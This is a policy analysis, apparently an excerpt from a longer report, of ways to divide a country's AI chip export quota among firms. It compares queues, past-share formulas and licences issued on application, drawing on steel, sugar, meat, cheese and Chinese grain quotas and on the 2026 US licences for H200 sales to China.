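The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and confirmed that the bureau had never enforced it. The rule is therefore useful as a worked-out design, but it provides no evidence about how firms behave in a queue for chips.

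### Who would win a race for chips

Because the design set no limit per application, a single buyer probably could have taken a country's whole three-year allowance with one purchase order on the first day. At the factory price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, enough servers to reach 790 million TPP would cost a little under $1 billion. That is an ordinary purchase for a big cloud operator, though a large one for a university or start-up.

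An applicant would need a signed order as well as money. A company that already buys from Nvidia or a server maker every quarter can add a country to its next order. A new customer has to pass the seller's checks and agree terms first, which may take months when demand exceeds supply. The exporter normally files the licence application, so a server maker with five customers in one country also decides whose application to file first. A government that chose a queue to avoid selecting firms itself would in practice leave much of the selection to the supplier.

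First come, first served also favours firms that already have power and buildings. BIS didn't make these a condition of an ordinary licence, so a firm could apply with only a plan for a data centre. But the licence lasted a year, and connecting a large site to the grid can take longer. If each B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, the servers that would fill a country's quota need around 25 megawatts before cooling. A firm with an empty, powered hall could accept delivery at once, but a firm without one would have to risk the licence expiring before the hall was ready, or pay for chips that sat in storage while newer models came out.

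Established cloud operators are ahead on all these counts, and they also employ people who know how to fill in an export licence application. That skill would matter as much here as distance did in the wine race. Distance itself would hardly matter, since firms file applications electronically and chips travel by air.

One reasonable defence of this outcome is that a firm with money, power and a signed order will probably put the chips to work sooner than its rivals. In Skully's analysis, first come, first served would match an ideal market if the lowest-cost suppliers always reached the front of the queue, match a lottery if arrival had nothing to do with cost, and do worse than a lottery if high-cost firms were quicker. With chips, the firms that are ready first are to some extent the ones that would use them well, but I would not expect a close match. Readiness at the opening date depends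 mostly on what a firm built in earlier years, so a local developer with plenty of paying customers but no data centre would come last. First come, first served also rewards firms for building data halls before they have any chips to put in them, and if several do so for the same quota, most of those halls will stand empty.

### Slowing the race

The usual remedy is to release the quota in instalments. The United States added quarterly limits to its steel quotas a month after they began, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Absolute Quota, Effective July 1, 2018* (2018). Quarterly instalments prevent one early rush from using up the whole year's quota, and a firm that misses one opening can try again three months later. But firms still race for each instalment, as farmers did four times a year under the quarterly cattle quota.

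Releasing a quota in instalments also works less well for chips than for steel. Spread evenly over twelve quarters, 790 million TPP comes to about 66 million a quarter, or some 4,200 H200-class chips shared among all the firms in a country. A developer that needs 10,000 chips in one place would have to win all of two successive quarterly releases and part of a third. BIS did raise the allowances of vetted national operators quarterly, in eight steps between early 2025 and 2027, but it released all at once the country totals for which firms would have competed.

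The authority can also stop rewarding small differences in speed. For the quarter that began on 1 April 2022, American customs treated all steel entries filed before 8:30 that morning as part of the same opening, so an importer gained nothing by filing at midnight. A chip authority could go further and treat every application from the first month as simultaneous. If those applications together exceeded the quota, it would need a rule for dividing the quota among them and would no longer be running a queue.

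A limit on what each firm can take would probably help more. With a ceiling of 10% of the country's total, or 79 million TPP, at least ten firms would share the quota, each with up to 5,000 H200-class chips. The limit has to cover a firm and all its affiliates over the whole period, because a firm could get around a per-application limit by filing twice and a per-company limit by registering subsidiaries. BIS's definition of a buyer in the small-order exception, which traces ownership to the ultimate parent, would work here too. The drawback is that nobody can build a large cluster, though a government worried about large clusters abroad may consider that a benefit.

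Australia combines two methods to allocate its quota for beef exports to the United States. It issues certificates first come, first served for as long as the quota seems likely to last, but if exporters use 85% of it before 1 October, the government divides the remainder according to their past shares. This keeps the inexpensive, open method in years of low demand and prevents a rush for the last of the quota when demand is high. Officials don't have to forecast demand because they can judge it from how quickly exporters use the quota.

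Under the trigger, exporters who expect a tight year still have a reason to hurry for the first 85%, and newcomers have little or no claim on the rest. With a country's quota of 790 million TPP, the trigger would hold back about 118 million, or 7,500 H200-class chips. But beef leaves Australia in many shipments over many months, so the government can see the threshold approaching. A single billion-dollar chip order could exceed it at once, so a chip quota would also need a limit per firm. A country that has only just begun to import advanced chips may also have no useful past shares to divide the rest by.

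## Shares based on past sales or production

Firms can't race for a quota that the authority divides according to what they did in earlier years. Under historical allocation, a firm's quota is

q = Q × a/A

where Q is the total quota, a is the firm's activity in a base period, such as its sales, and A is the combined activity of all eligible firms in that period. If firms sold 400 units in the base period and one of them sold 60, it gets 15% of the quota. The authority has to decide which activity to count, over how many years, and whether to keep those years fixed or move them forward.

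### Which activity to count

Farm quotas are usually allocated by past production or exports. Allocating by production gives quota to firms that make the good, even if they never export it, and none to traders that export other firms' output. Allocating by exports gives quota to whoever shipped the goods. Castalia's *Quota allocation mechanisms* (2023), a consultants' report to the New Zealand Meat Board, judged exports harder to inflate than production, although a firm could still ship low-value goods to build up its export record.

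Exports to the restricted market are a poor basis for setting shares once the quota binds. If every firm ships its full amount, a firm with 20% of the quota makes 20% of the shipments and so gets 20% again the next year. A firm with no quota ships nothing and gets nothing, however often the authority updates the base. A newcomer could build a record under a TRQ by paying the higher tariff, if the authority counts those sales, but under a chip cap it needs credit for something it does outside the cap.

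Australia gives some credit of this kind in its sheepmeat and goatmeat quotas for the European Union and the United Kingdom. It bases 80% of an exporter's allocation on its share of shipments to the market the quota covers, and 20% on its share of shipments to the rest of the world. Suppose a firm makes 30% of the shipments to the rest of the world but has never sold in the EU. In the first year it gets 6% of the EU quota. If all firms ship their full amounts, in the second year it gets 80% of that 6% plus another 6%, for a total of 10.8%. The gap to 30% shrinks by a fifth each year, so the firm gets about 20% in the fifth year. Australia also excludes any exporter whose share is less than 12 tonnes, so a very small newcomer gets nothing until it has grown elsewhere.

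With AI chips, each possible measure favours different firms.

| Activity | Firms it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought in the capped country | Established local buyers | Shares repeat themselves once the cap binds |
| Chips installed anywhere | Global cloud operators | Size elsewhere is a poor guide to local demand |
| Computing power used to serve local customers | Firms with local business, including developers that rent chips | Firms can inflate it by trading with affiliates |

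Measuring the base in TPP gives more credit for newer, faster chips, so it favours the firms that bought most recently. BIS's January 2026 rule also uses past sales, but to set the total for each chip rather than any buyer's share.

### How far the shares lag behind the market

When governments divide a quota among countries, the convention in trade law is to base shares on an average of the three years before the restriction began, according to Skully. A fixed base keeps using those years, while a rolling base drops the oldest year and adds the newest.

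Suppose a firm's true market share, the share it would have without the quota, is zero before year 1, 15% in year 1 and 30% from year 2 on. Assume also that the market stays the same size and that the authority calculates shares from worldwide sales, which the quota doesn't limit.

| Year | True share | Quota, fixed base | Quota, one-year rolling base | Quota, three-year rolling average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
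| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Under the fixed base, the firm never gets any quota. Under the three-year average, it gets its full share in year 5, three years after it reached that share of the market. Its shortfall over the five years adds up to 60% of one year's quota. If the quota is 50,000 chips a year, the shortfall is 30,000 chips. At the earlier illustrative value of $30,000 per chip, the rights to export them are worth $900 million.

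Other firms get those chips, including firms in decline. A rival whose true share fell from 30% to zero over the same two years would still get 30% of the quota in year 1, then 25%, 15% and 5% in the next three years. If it can't sell or return what it doesn't need, some of the quota will go unused.

The one-year base halves the newcomer's shortfall, but a strike, a late delivery or one unusually large order can then determine a firm's quota for the whole following year.

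Any rolling base also gives firms a reason to inflate their records. Suppose that firms sell 400 units a year worldwide, the quota is 100 units and the rent is 0.30 a unit. For a small firm, each extra sale earns roughly a quarter of a unit of quota over the following years, worth 0.075, so the firm gains even if it sells at a loss, as long as the loss is smaller than that. The share formula is the contest formula from earlier, with sales in place of lobbying. If the base period ended before anyone expected a quota, firms can no longer improve their records, but newcomers get no quota.

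### New Zealand's meat export quotas

New Zealand uses a three-year rolling base for most of its beef and sheepmeat export quotas to the United States, the EU and the UK. The Meat Board, a statutory body, sets aside a small reserve for new entrants, then divides the rest among companies in proportion to their production over the latest three years.

Castalia found that this method can reward high-cost processors for having a long production record, and that established firms could become less efficient without losing access to the market. A large producer could also keep receiving quota for a market it didn't export to, because passing quota to another firm does not reduce the producer's next allocation. Castalia drew these findings from how the formula works and did not compare companies' costs. It did have usage figures for the EU and UK sheepmeat quota. Every year from 1999, more firms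 used this quota than had received any at the start of the year, because the original holders transferred some of it. The initial allocation had therefore missed firms that had a use for quota.

Castalia nevertheless recommended that the Board keep past shares and count exports alongside production. The Board had just begun to do this for quotas under a new trade agreement with the UK, where it allocates 80.75% by production, 15.75% by exports and the rest to new entrants. Counting exports would give specialist exporters quota in their own right and let those that had relied on transfers build a record. The industry was also already familiar with most of the system. Castalia thought that auctions might produce more value, but only if demand was consistently high, and that they would cost more to run. It knew of no research on combining production and export records, and had no results from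 the UK quotas, which had started only in May 2023.

This advice seems to contradict Skully's low ranking of historical allocation, but Skully assumes that firms can't trade their rights, and New Zealand lets them. The Board is also legally required to seek the best returns for the country's meat industry, so it has less reason than a chip authority to object if established firms keep the rent.

Most of New Zealand's quotas have also gone unfilled for about a decade because exporters found good prices elsewhere. Firms that wanted quota could get it, so a poor division did little harm, and those years are weak evidence of how the system would work for scarce chips. The sheepmeat figures from before 2009 are more useful because firms were then using the whole quota, and the initial allocation still left out some of the eventual users. Castalia suggested instead using first come, first served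 while a quota goes unfilled, and dividing it in advance only once firms fill it consistently.

### US sugar and shares from 1975 to 1981

The US sugar quota is a harder test of historical allocation because sugar usually costs much more in the United States than on the world market, which makes the right to sell there valuable. Skully traced the quota's history in *U.S. TRQs for Peanuts, Sugar, and Tobacco* (2000). In 1934 the United States divided its sugar imports among supplying countries according to their trade in 1931 to 1933. It made small changes in 1948 and 1956, and reassigned Cuba's large share after imposing an embargo. The quota lapsed in 1974. When the government brought it back in 1982, it used each country's share of imports from 1975 to 1981, and it still uses those shares.

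World sugar prices were so high during parts of 1975 to 1981 that almost any producer could sell at a profit. The base therefore included suppliers that could not have competed in an ordinary year. To estimate the distortion, Skully looked at sugar that American refiners may import outside the quota if they re-export it within 90 days. Refiners can buy this sugar from any country except Cuba, so their purchases roughly indicate which countries would supply the market without country shares.

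| Supplier | Share of quota-free imports | Share of the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Colombia | 20.2% | 2.3% |
| Costa Rica | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Honduras | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Dominican Republic | 9.2% | 17.0% |
| El Salvador and Nicaragua | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| All others | 1.6% | 69.2% |

The comparison may exaggerate the distortion, since Guatemala might not have been able to supply 39% of American sugar imports at the same cost. But countries that together held 69% of the quota sold almost nothing where refiners could choose freely.

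Countries can fill their quotas and still waste resources. When Skully was writing, Taiwan always filled its American sugar quota of about 24,000 short tons, although it didn't produce enough sugar for its own people. It imported another 24,000 tons, usually from Australia or Thailand, to replace what it had exported. Shipping Australian sugar straight to the United States would have been cheaper, but the rules required sugar grown in Taiwan.

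Unused quota has become a larger problem as the shares have aged. *Sugar Program* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that imports fell short of the quota by an average of 13% from 2006 to 2022, compared with GAO's earlier figure of about 3% for 1996 to 1998. Seven of the 40 countries with quota had shipped no raw sugar under it for 15 years, although one of them, Mexico, exports under a separate agreement. The old shares only partly explain the shortfall, because officials often reassigned unused quota too late in the year for other countries to ship more. For fiscal 2024 they reassigned 223,740 tonnes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Unused In-Quota Quantity of Sugar TRQ Reallocated to Exporting Countries*. That is about a fifth of the minimum quota. Officials also divide reassigned quota by historical share, among the countries able to ship more.

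Skully compared historical allocation to a lottery with a single draw. High-cost suppliers can also win quota under first come, first served and licensing on demand, but those methods hold a new draw each year. Under historical allocation, one year's mistakes last until someone revises the base. He therefore rated historical allocation's risk of biasing trade as very high, above every other method, and its risk of underfill as moderate.

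Sugar shares belong to countries, but a chip authority would probably divide its quota among firms, as governments did with textile quotas. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, an international system of textile quotas, exporting governments divided their quotas among their own firms, mostly by past performance. Skully cites a 1995 study by Irene Trela and John Whalley that found this internal division caused eight times as much inefficiency as the importing countries' restrictions.

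### When politics can reassign the shares

Trade law lets governments adjust country shares when some suppliers become more efficient than others, but Skully knew of no government that had done so. Holders are unlikely to agree on new shares, because any gain for one is a loss for another. The US Trade Representative's office told GAO that it might lawfully replace the sugar shares with a first-come, first-served system, shares based on a new period, or shares that all the holders accepted. It added that other countries might challenge any change.

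Domestic politics can have the same effect. American tobacco farmers received production quotas based on what they had sold from 1930 to 1932. In 1977, quota owners in North Carolina could lease their rights only within their own county, and rents ranged from 6 to 60 cents a pound. Skully cites an estimate that, if leasing across county lines had been allowed that year, quota owners would have gained $30.7 million and growers would have lost $18.5 million, for a net gain of $12.2 million. Owners and growers in the same county were on opposite sides, so legislators had little reason to take up the reform.

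Where reassignment is possible, firms will spend money to influence it. *Rent Seeking with Politically Contestable Rights to Tariff-rate Import Quotas* (Hranaiova and de Gorter, 2005) models a government that may give licences to importers, exporters or both. In the model, firms first spend money competing for licences, then bargain over the import price, which determines how they split the rent.

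In the model, firms don't spend the entire rent, because they are uncertain who will get the rights. They waste more of it when the rights become more likely to go to the country where firms compete harder for them. The contest formula from earlier is simpler than the model but shows the same effect. Suppose a right worth $100 million is equally likely to go to one of two sellers or one of ten buyers. Each group competes for an expected $50 million, so the sellers spend $25 million and the buyers $45 million, for a total of $70 million. If the chance that a buyer gets the right rises to 80%, the sellers spend $10 million and the buyers $72 million, for a total of $82 million.

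Hranaiova and de Gorter also found that firms waste less when some of them already have market power, and that issuing several licences reduces spending. The contest for licences may also change the structure of the market. For chips, these results suggest that firms would spend less on lobbying if the rights went to the few makers instead of their many customers, but a dominant maker could then keep more of the rent.

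A formula based on past shares reduces lobbying only if firms expect it to last. Even then, they will lobby over the base period, because it determines their quotas for years. For the growing firm in the table, using year 2 as a fixed base instead of year 1 would double its share of the quota from 15% to 30%. If the whole quota is worth $100 million a year, the later base year is worth an extra $15 million a year to the firm, or $75 million over five years before discounting. If firms expect the government to reopen the formula, they have reason to lobby every year. In the United States, they would have good grounds to expect this, because BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within months of issuing it.

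### The case for past shares

If the formula lasts, a firm can calculate most of its quota before the year begins and order chips, buildings and power to match. It doesn't have to apply before other firms or outbid them. The authority can work from sales and customs records, and once it has chosen the formula, officials make few decisions that firms could try to influence. These advantages are substantial for a small office with little experience of running auctions.

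Allocating by past shares also protects investments firms made before the cap. A cloud operator may have built a data hall when it could buy as many chips as it wanted. If the authority then gives it none, the hall stands empty, and other firms will hesitate to build wherever they think a cap might follow. Skully accepted that a quota can justify compensating the suppliers it harms, but argued that the justification disappears once a supplier could no longer compete without the rent. By then, the quota is harming the cheaper firms it keeps out. In the chip market, the justification should fade quickly because old chips soon lose their value, although buildings and power connections last longer.

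### Choosing a base period for AI firms

Past shares are a better basis for AI chip quotas when the quota holders are cloud operators than when they are developers. Cloud operators need land, buildings and grid connections, which take years to arrange, so an operator's capacity last year is a reasonable guide to what it can use this year. Developers can rent computing power and grow much faster. If the leading developers change within a year, a three-year average gives most of the quota to firms that have already lost their lead.

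A shorter base reduces the delay. In the earlier example, the three-year average ran about two years behind the market. If the authority used the latest four quarters and updated the shares every quarter, the average delay would be about seven and a half months. But chip purchases are irregular. A developer that rents a large new cluster every 18 months would look like a leading buyer in some periods and have no purchases in others. Short periods are also easier to manipulate, since a quarter of inflated sales would be one of only four in a firm's record. And changing quotas every quarter removes much of the method's appeal, because a firm can't plan a data centre around them.

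The base years should also be free of earlier restrictions, or the shares will reproduce the effects of those restrictions. GAO noted that the American sugar market was last relatively open from 1975 to 1981, which helps explain why officials chose those years. For advanced chips going to China, the equivalent period ended in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an earlier base would leave out most of the growth in demand for AI services. Later years would favour firms that received licences under the controls, and the authority could hardly give firms credit for smuggled chips. The problem is smaller in Brazil or Indonesia, where BIS's new licence requirements came later, so 2025 would be a less distorted base.

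No base period is likely to work well for developers. Allocating by past shares is easier to justify for cloud operators, if those shares cover only part of the quota and expire on a published date. For example, an authority could allocate 60% of the quota by operators' installed TPP in the first year, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, and use another method for the rest. An operator with 30% of the installed TPP would be guaranteed 18% of the total quota in the first year, 12% in the second and 6% in the third. After that, it would have to compete for all its chips.

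## Licences issued on application

Under licensing on demand, an authority asks firms how much quota they want now instead of relying on past shares, which are a poor guide to what fast-growing developers need. It collects all the requests before granting any, so firms have no reason to race to apply, and a start-up can ask for as much as an established company. If requests exceed the quota, cutting them all equally tempts firms to ask for more than they need. If officials choose among the applicants, their decisions are hard for outsiders to check.

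### From request to licence

The European Union uses equal cuts for many of its farm import quotas and calls the procedure simultaneous examination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/386* (2019) lists quotas for beef, poultry, garlic, rice and sugar among them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission sets the amount available and the dates for applying. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/761* (2020), firms normally apply in the first seven days of the month before the quota period starts, or in the first seven days of any month during it.
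2. Each firm asks its national authority for a stated amount, and provides a deposit and any proof of past trade that the quota requires.
3. National authorities report the total requested to the Commission.
4. If the requests fit within the quota, every firm gets what it asked for. If they don't, the Commission calculates the fraction it can grant.
5. National authorities issue licences for that fraction of each request. Firms can apply for any unused quota in the next part of the period.

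The fraction is

a = Q/R

where Q is the quota and R is the total of all requests. A firm that asks for r units gets a × r.

In 1997, the EU allocated 44 of its 87 farm quotas by issuing licences on application, according to Bureau and Tangermann's *Tariff Rate Quotas in The EU*. The EU told them that it didn't cut all applications equally for some quotas because demand was so high that each importer would have received too little.

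Small allocations can also leave quota unused. Goods travel in full containers or lorries, as Skully pointed out, and a reduced allocation rarely comes to a whole number of them. A firm that asks for eight containers and gets 30% has a licence for 2.4. It will probably ship two, and if it can't sell the rest of the licence, a sixth of its quota goes unused. The smallest useful amount may be much larger for a chip buyer than for a food importer, who can use a single container load. A developer that needs 1,000 chips working together to train a model may have little use for 300.

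Some countries therefore set a minimum size for each licence. But if 50 firms apply for a quota of 100 units and the minimum is five, the authority can give licences to at most 20 of them, perhaps chosen by lottery.

### Why equal cuts invite inflated requests

Suppose the quota is 100 units and two firms each need 80. What each firm gets depends on what both ask for.

| Firm A asks for | Firm B asks for | Fraction granted | Firm A gets | Firm B gets |
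|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 160 | 80 | 41.7% | 67 | 33 |
| 160 | 160 | 31.3% | 50 | 50 |
| 320 | 80 | 25% | 80 | 20 |

Firm A can get everything it needs by asking for four times as much as firm B. Firm B has the same incentive, so if A asks for 320, B should ask for 1,280. The shares follow the earlier contest formula, with requests in place of lobbying. But unlike lobbying, a request costs almost nothing, so neither firm has a reason to stop raising its request.

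If every firm exaggerates equally, as in the third row, the shares are the same as they would be with honest requests. Skully noted that shares change when some firms exaggerate more than others. Newcomers are likely to lose out because they don't know how much their rivals usually add.

Exaggeration also makes it hard for firms to plan. A firm that needs 80 units and expects to get a quarter of its request will ask for 320. If the authority grants half, the firm gets 160 units and can use only 80. If it grants an eighth, the firm gets 40, half of what it needs.

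### Deposits

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/760* (2020) requires an importer to lodge a deposit to get a licence. The authority returns the deposit on any part of the request that it cuts, and the importer gets the rest back by using the licence. An importer loses money if it doesn't use the quota it holds, but on any part of its request that is cut, it loses only the use of the deposit while it waits.

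Suppose a chip authority requires a deposit of $5,000 for each chip requested. A developer that needs 1,000 chips and expects to get a quarter of its request asks for 4,000 and must deposit $20 million. If it borrows the money at 12% a year and waits two months for a decision, it pays $400,000 in interest, or $400 for each chip it gets. A large cloud operator that borrows at 6% pays half as much. Both amounts are small compared with a right worth perhaps $30,000 a chip, so both firms will still exaggerate their requests if they can raise the deposit, which a start-up may be unable to do.

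The larger risk is that the developer gets more chips than it needs. If the authority grants half of the request instead of a quarter, the developer gets a licence for 2,000 chips. It can lose $5 million on the 1,000 it doesn't need, unless it is allowed to transfer them to another firm. A deposit therefore discourages exaggerated requests mainly when firms can't predict what share the authority will grant.

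An authority could instead keep part of the deposit on every unit requested, whether or not it grants the unit. That would discourage inflated requests directly. It would also turn the application into a spending contest, although the government, rather than lobbyists, would collect the money.

Paperwork adds to a small firm's costs. An EU importer that brings in its goods on time but submits the proof late loses 3% of its deposit for each day of delay, and the whole deposit after 34 days. A large trader employs people to meet such deadlines.

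Deposits don't guarantee that firms use their licences. According to Bureau and Tangermann, the EU reported the amounts on its licences to the WTO as if they were imports. When a WTO committee questioned this, the EU replied that the deposit made firms unlikely to take a licence and not import. But a firm will give up its deposit whenever importing would lose it more money, for example after prices fall. A chip authority should count deliveries as well as licences.

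### Proof of orders and past trade

An authority can also ask for evidence that an applicant is a real buyer, such as the purchase order that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. But purchase orders work poorly with equal cuts. A firm that orders 160 units and gets a licence for 67 needs a contract that lets it reduce the order, and if it can do so without penalty, the order is weak evidence of what it needs. A chip maker is also more likely to offer flexible terms to a large customer than to a start-up, which may have to pay in advance as well.

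The EU relies more on past trade. For many quotas, an applicant has to show that it traded a minimum quantity of similar products in each of two consecutive 12-month periods. The European Commission says this requirement is meant to reduce speculative applications. A new firm therefore has to trade for two years before it can apply for one of these quotas.

The EU's cheese exports to the United States are closer to the chip case, because the exporting side issues the licences. Here too, when exporters ask for more than the American quota allows, the European Commission calculates and publishes the fraction of each request it will grant. Exporters can't transfer their licences, and to apply they must have exported cheese to the United States in at least one of the three previous calendar years. A similar requirement for chips would shut out every developer that had not already received chips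 in the capped country.

### Ceilings on requests

A ceiling limits what a firm can gain by exaggerating. If the authority in the two-firm example accepts no request above 80, both firms ask for 80 and get 50. This works only if the ceiling is a good measure of what each firm can use.

For its most sensitive quotas, the EU bases the ceiling on a firm's average yearly imports of the product over two recent 12-month periods. No firm's ceiling can exceed 15% of the quota, and national authorities reject any application above the ceiling. The Commission chose 15% to balance the record of large importers against the interests of new and smaller ones.

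When quota is scarce, every firm will ask for its full ceiling, so equal percentage cuts divide the quota in proportion to the ceilings. Because the ceilings depend on past imports, the result is close to historical allocation, with a limit on the largest firms. A firm that has never imported the product has a ceiling of zero, but it can build a record by taking over another firm's licence and importing under it.

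Under a 15% limit, at least seven firms are also needed to fill the quota, because six can take only 90%. In a country with four eligible cloud operators, 40% of a chip quota would go unused. The EU guards against this by lifting the import-based ceiling for the rest of the period if requests still fall short of the quota after nine months.

Chip authorities could base ceilings on electrical capacity instead. At 14 kilowatts per B300 server, one megawatt can power about 570 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. An operator could prove its capacity with a grid connection and an empty hall, and a developer could use a signed agreement to rent space. This would treat new and old firms more equally than basing ceilings on past purchases. However, a small developer would have to commit to the space before it knew how many chips it would get.

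Any ceiling gives firms a reason to apply under several names. For quotas that require registration, the EU checks whether applicants have links such as a 25% shareholding, a close family relationship or shared directors. Linked firms can still apply separately if each does real business beyond applying for quota. This rule stops shell companies, but a group with several working subsidiaries can still apply up to the ceiling through each one.

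### China's grain quotas

Chinese officials have much more discretion over import quotas for wheat, corn and rice. The tariff is 1% within the quota and 65% beyond it, so a certificate to import at the lower rate can be very valuable. *Firms, Agricultural Imports, and Tariff-Rate Quotas* (Grant, Xie and Boys, 2022) used customs records to study which firms imported under these quotas.

The government reserves 90% of the wheat quota, 60% of the corn quota and 50% of the rice quota for state trading. Only COFCO, a state-owned grain company, is eligible for those shares. Other firms apply in the second half of October for the following year's quota. The national planning agency publishes a list of applicants in December, accepts comments for two weeks and issues certificates by 1 January.

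The agency names factors such as past imports, processing capacity and production, but it doesn't publish how much each one counts, so an applicant can't tell how it ranks. Suppose one firm scores 90 for past imports and 40 for capacity, while another scores 40 and 80. The first firm wins 75 to 52 if past imports count for 70% of the total and capacity for 30%, but loses 68 to 55 if those weights are reversed. The agency also keeps secret which firms receive quota and how much they get.

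Much of the quota went unused while private firms were asking for more.

| Grain and share | Used in 2012 | Used in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, COFCO's share | 31% | 26% |
| Wheat, other firms' share | 114% | 90% |
| Corn, COFCO's share | 91% | 8% |
| Corn, other firms' share | 46% | 85% |

Other firms could exceed 100%, presumably because some of the state share reached them. In 2017, importers left about 6.5 million of the 9.6 million tonnes of wheat quota unused, and 4.4 million of the 7.2 million tonnes of corn. Yet wheat and corn had recently cost more than twice as much in China as on the world market, and over 2,000 firms a year applied for grain certificates from 2015 to 2017. Differences in quality and freight costs could explain part of the price gap, but probably not all of it. By Skully's price test, the unused quota looks like underfill. Grant and colleagues cite a 2009 study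 that attributed low use mainly to ample Chinese harvests, but that study predates the years in the table.

Officials may also have used their discretion to divide the private share among too many firms. After China's transition period as a new WTO member ended in 2011, more private firms imported wheat, but each imported less on average. Grant and colleagues suggest that officials may prefer to divide quota evenly among provinces to avoid appearing to favour any. A firm with a certificate for a few thousand tonnes has to combine its purchase with those of other firms to fill a ship.

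### Testing the September reallocation

China has a procedure for reallocating unused grain import quota. Holders must return any quota they won't use by 15 September at the latest, other firms apply for it between 1 and 15 September, and the planning agency issues new certificates by 1 October. If the procedure worked well, more private firms should have imported grain in the last months of the year, or each should have imported more.

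Grant and colleagues tested this with monthly imports from 2007 to 2017. They compared wheat, corn and rice, which had quotas, with grains that had none, such as barley and sorghum. For each group, they measured the change after September in the number of private firms importing, the average amount each imported and the state's share of imports. They then subtracted the change in the quota-free grains from the change in the quota grains. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any seasonal change that affects both groups equally.

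They found no clear effect on any of these. Over the full period, the number of private importers rose by about seven more for the quota grains than for the others, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. From 2012 to 2017 the estimate was nine extra firms, with a 95% range from about two fewer to 20 more, so the reallocation could have helped some firms to enter without the test detecting it. Average imports per firm showed no sign of rising in either period.

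The comparison also depends on both groups of grain following the same seasonal pattern when no quota is reallocated. They may not, since private firms bought much of their wheat in March and their corn in June. Tracking returned quota to its new holders would be a more direct test, but China doesn't publish how much is returned or who gets it.

The United States alleged that COFCO did not have to return unused quota. If so, the largest block of unused quota never entered the reallocation. Grant and colleagues found no response to this allegation in China's submission to the WTO.

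### The WTO ruling

The United States brought its complaint in December 2016, and 17 other WTO members joined as third parties. China argued that the amounts firms received were confidential business information. It also pointed out that American sugar rules let officials consider "other relevant factors" when they issue certificates.

The panel largely sided with the United States in a report that the WTO adopted in May 2019. It found fault with China's eligibility criteria, its principles for allocating quota, its reallocation procedure and its handling of the state and private shares. It also objected to the rules on how holders had to use wheat and corn certificates. The system as a whole broke China's commitment to run its quotas transparently, predictably and fairly, without inhibiting their use.

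China said it would comply by the end of 2019, and the deadline later moved to 29 June 2021. In July 2021 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, saying China had not complied. China disagreed, and the WTO set up a second panel on 30 August to review the matter, according to Congressional Research Service analyst Regmi (2021). The US Trade Representative's undated case page, *Tariff Rate Quotas for Certain Agricultural Products*, lists the dispute as pending. An applicant harmed by an opaque decision in 2016 would have waited at least five years for a remedy. Chips would be obsolete by then, so a chip authority needs a much faster way to review its decisions.

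### When discretion is worth having

Equal cuts don't suit every chip quota. A formula gives two eligible firms the same fraction of their requests even if one would serve hospitals and the other would add to a large idle stock. A formula also can't account for a late report that an applicant's supplier has diverted chips, unless a rule already covers that case. Officials can weigh such facts, and they can give one developer enough chips to be useful instead of giving ten too few. BIS already uses this kind of judgement when it reviews AI chip licences case by case.

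Screening applicants before dividing the quota reduces the need for discretion, because officials can settle most security questions at that stage. They then mainly have to choose between public purposes, such as cheaper computing for universities or more competition among cloud operators. Governments can reasonably disagree about those purposes, but they can state and weight them in advance.

Outsiders could check the decisions if the authority published four things:

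| What to publish | When | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and their weights | Before firms apply | Whether officials changed the test to suit an applicant |
| Each firm's request, scores and award | After the decision | Whether awards follow the weights |
| How many requests failed on security and how many lost out for lack of quota | After the decision | Whether officials use security to hide rationing |
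| Quota used, returned and reassigned | Every quarter | Whether idle quota reaches other firms |

For quotas that require registration, the EU names the firms that held licences, but only after the quota period ends, and its rules don't require it to publish the amounts. China names the applicants but not the firms that received quota. Neither publishes both lists, so outsiders can't compare the firms that got quota with those that didn't.

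If the authority publishes its scoring weights, firms will tailor their applications to them, and if it publishes the number of chips each developer requests, competitors can learn about that developer's plans. It can limit the first problem by scoring things that are hard to fake, such as working electrical capacity, and the second by publishing amounts in broad bands or after a few months. If it has to keep the evidence behind a security refusal secret, a security-cleared inspector from outside the licensing office could rescore a random sample of applications and publish how often the new scores differed from the originals.

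## The 2026 US licences for AI chips to China

In the first half of 2026, BIS decided how many advanced AI chips specific Chinese firms could each buy. Such decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's record of these, dated 11 May. No other government has divided a limited number of AI chips among competing firms with so much of the result made public.

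### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule implementing this policy took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The bandwidth limit partly compensates for the fact that TPP doesn't measure memory.

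The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for chips that a Chinese company orders for a data centre in a third country, or that ship to China directly from a factory in Taiwan.

The rule limits exports of each chip model to half the total TPP that US customers received between the model's launch and the application date. Since every chip of the same model has the same TPP, this means half the number of chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. That would put the limit at about 1 million, close to the 900,000 H200-equivalents mentioned earlier.

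Because the count runs from the model's launch, the limit can rise but never fall. It stops rising when US customers move on to newer chips. Each model has its own limit, so AMD can't use any unused part of Nvidia's. The rule has no provision for dividing the limit among Chinese buyers.

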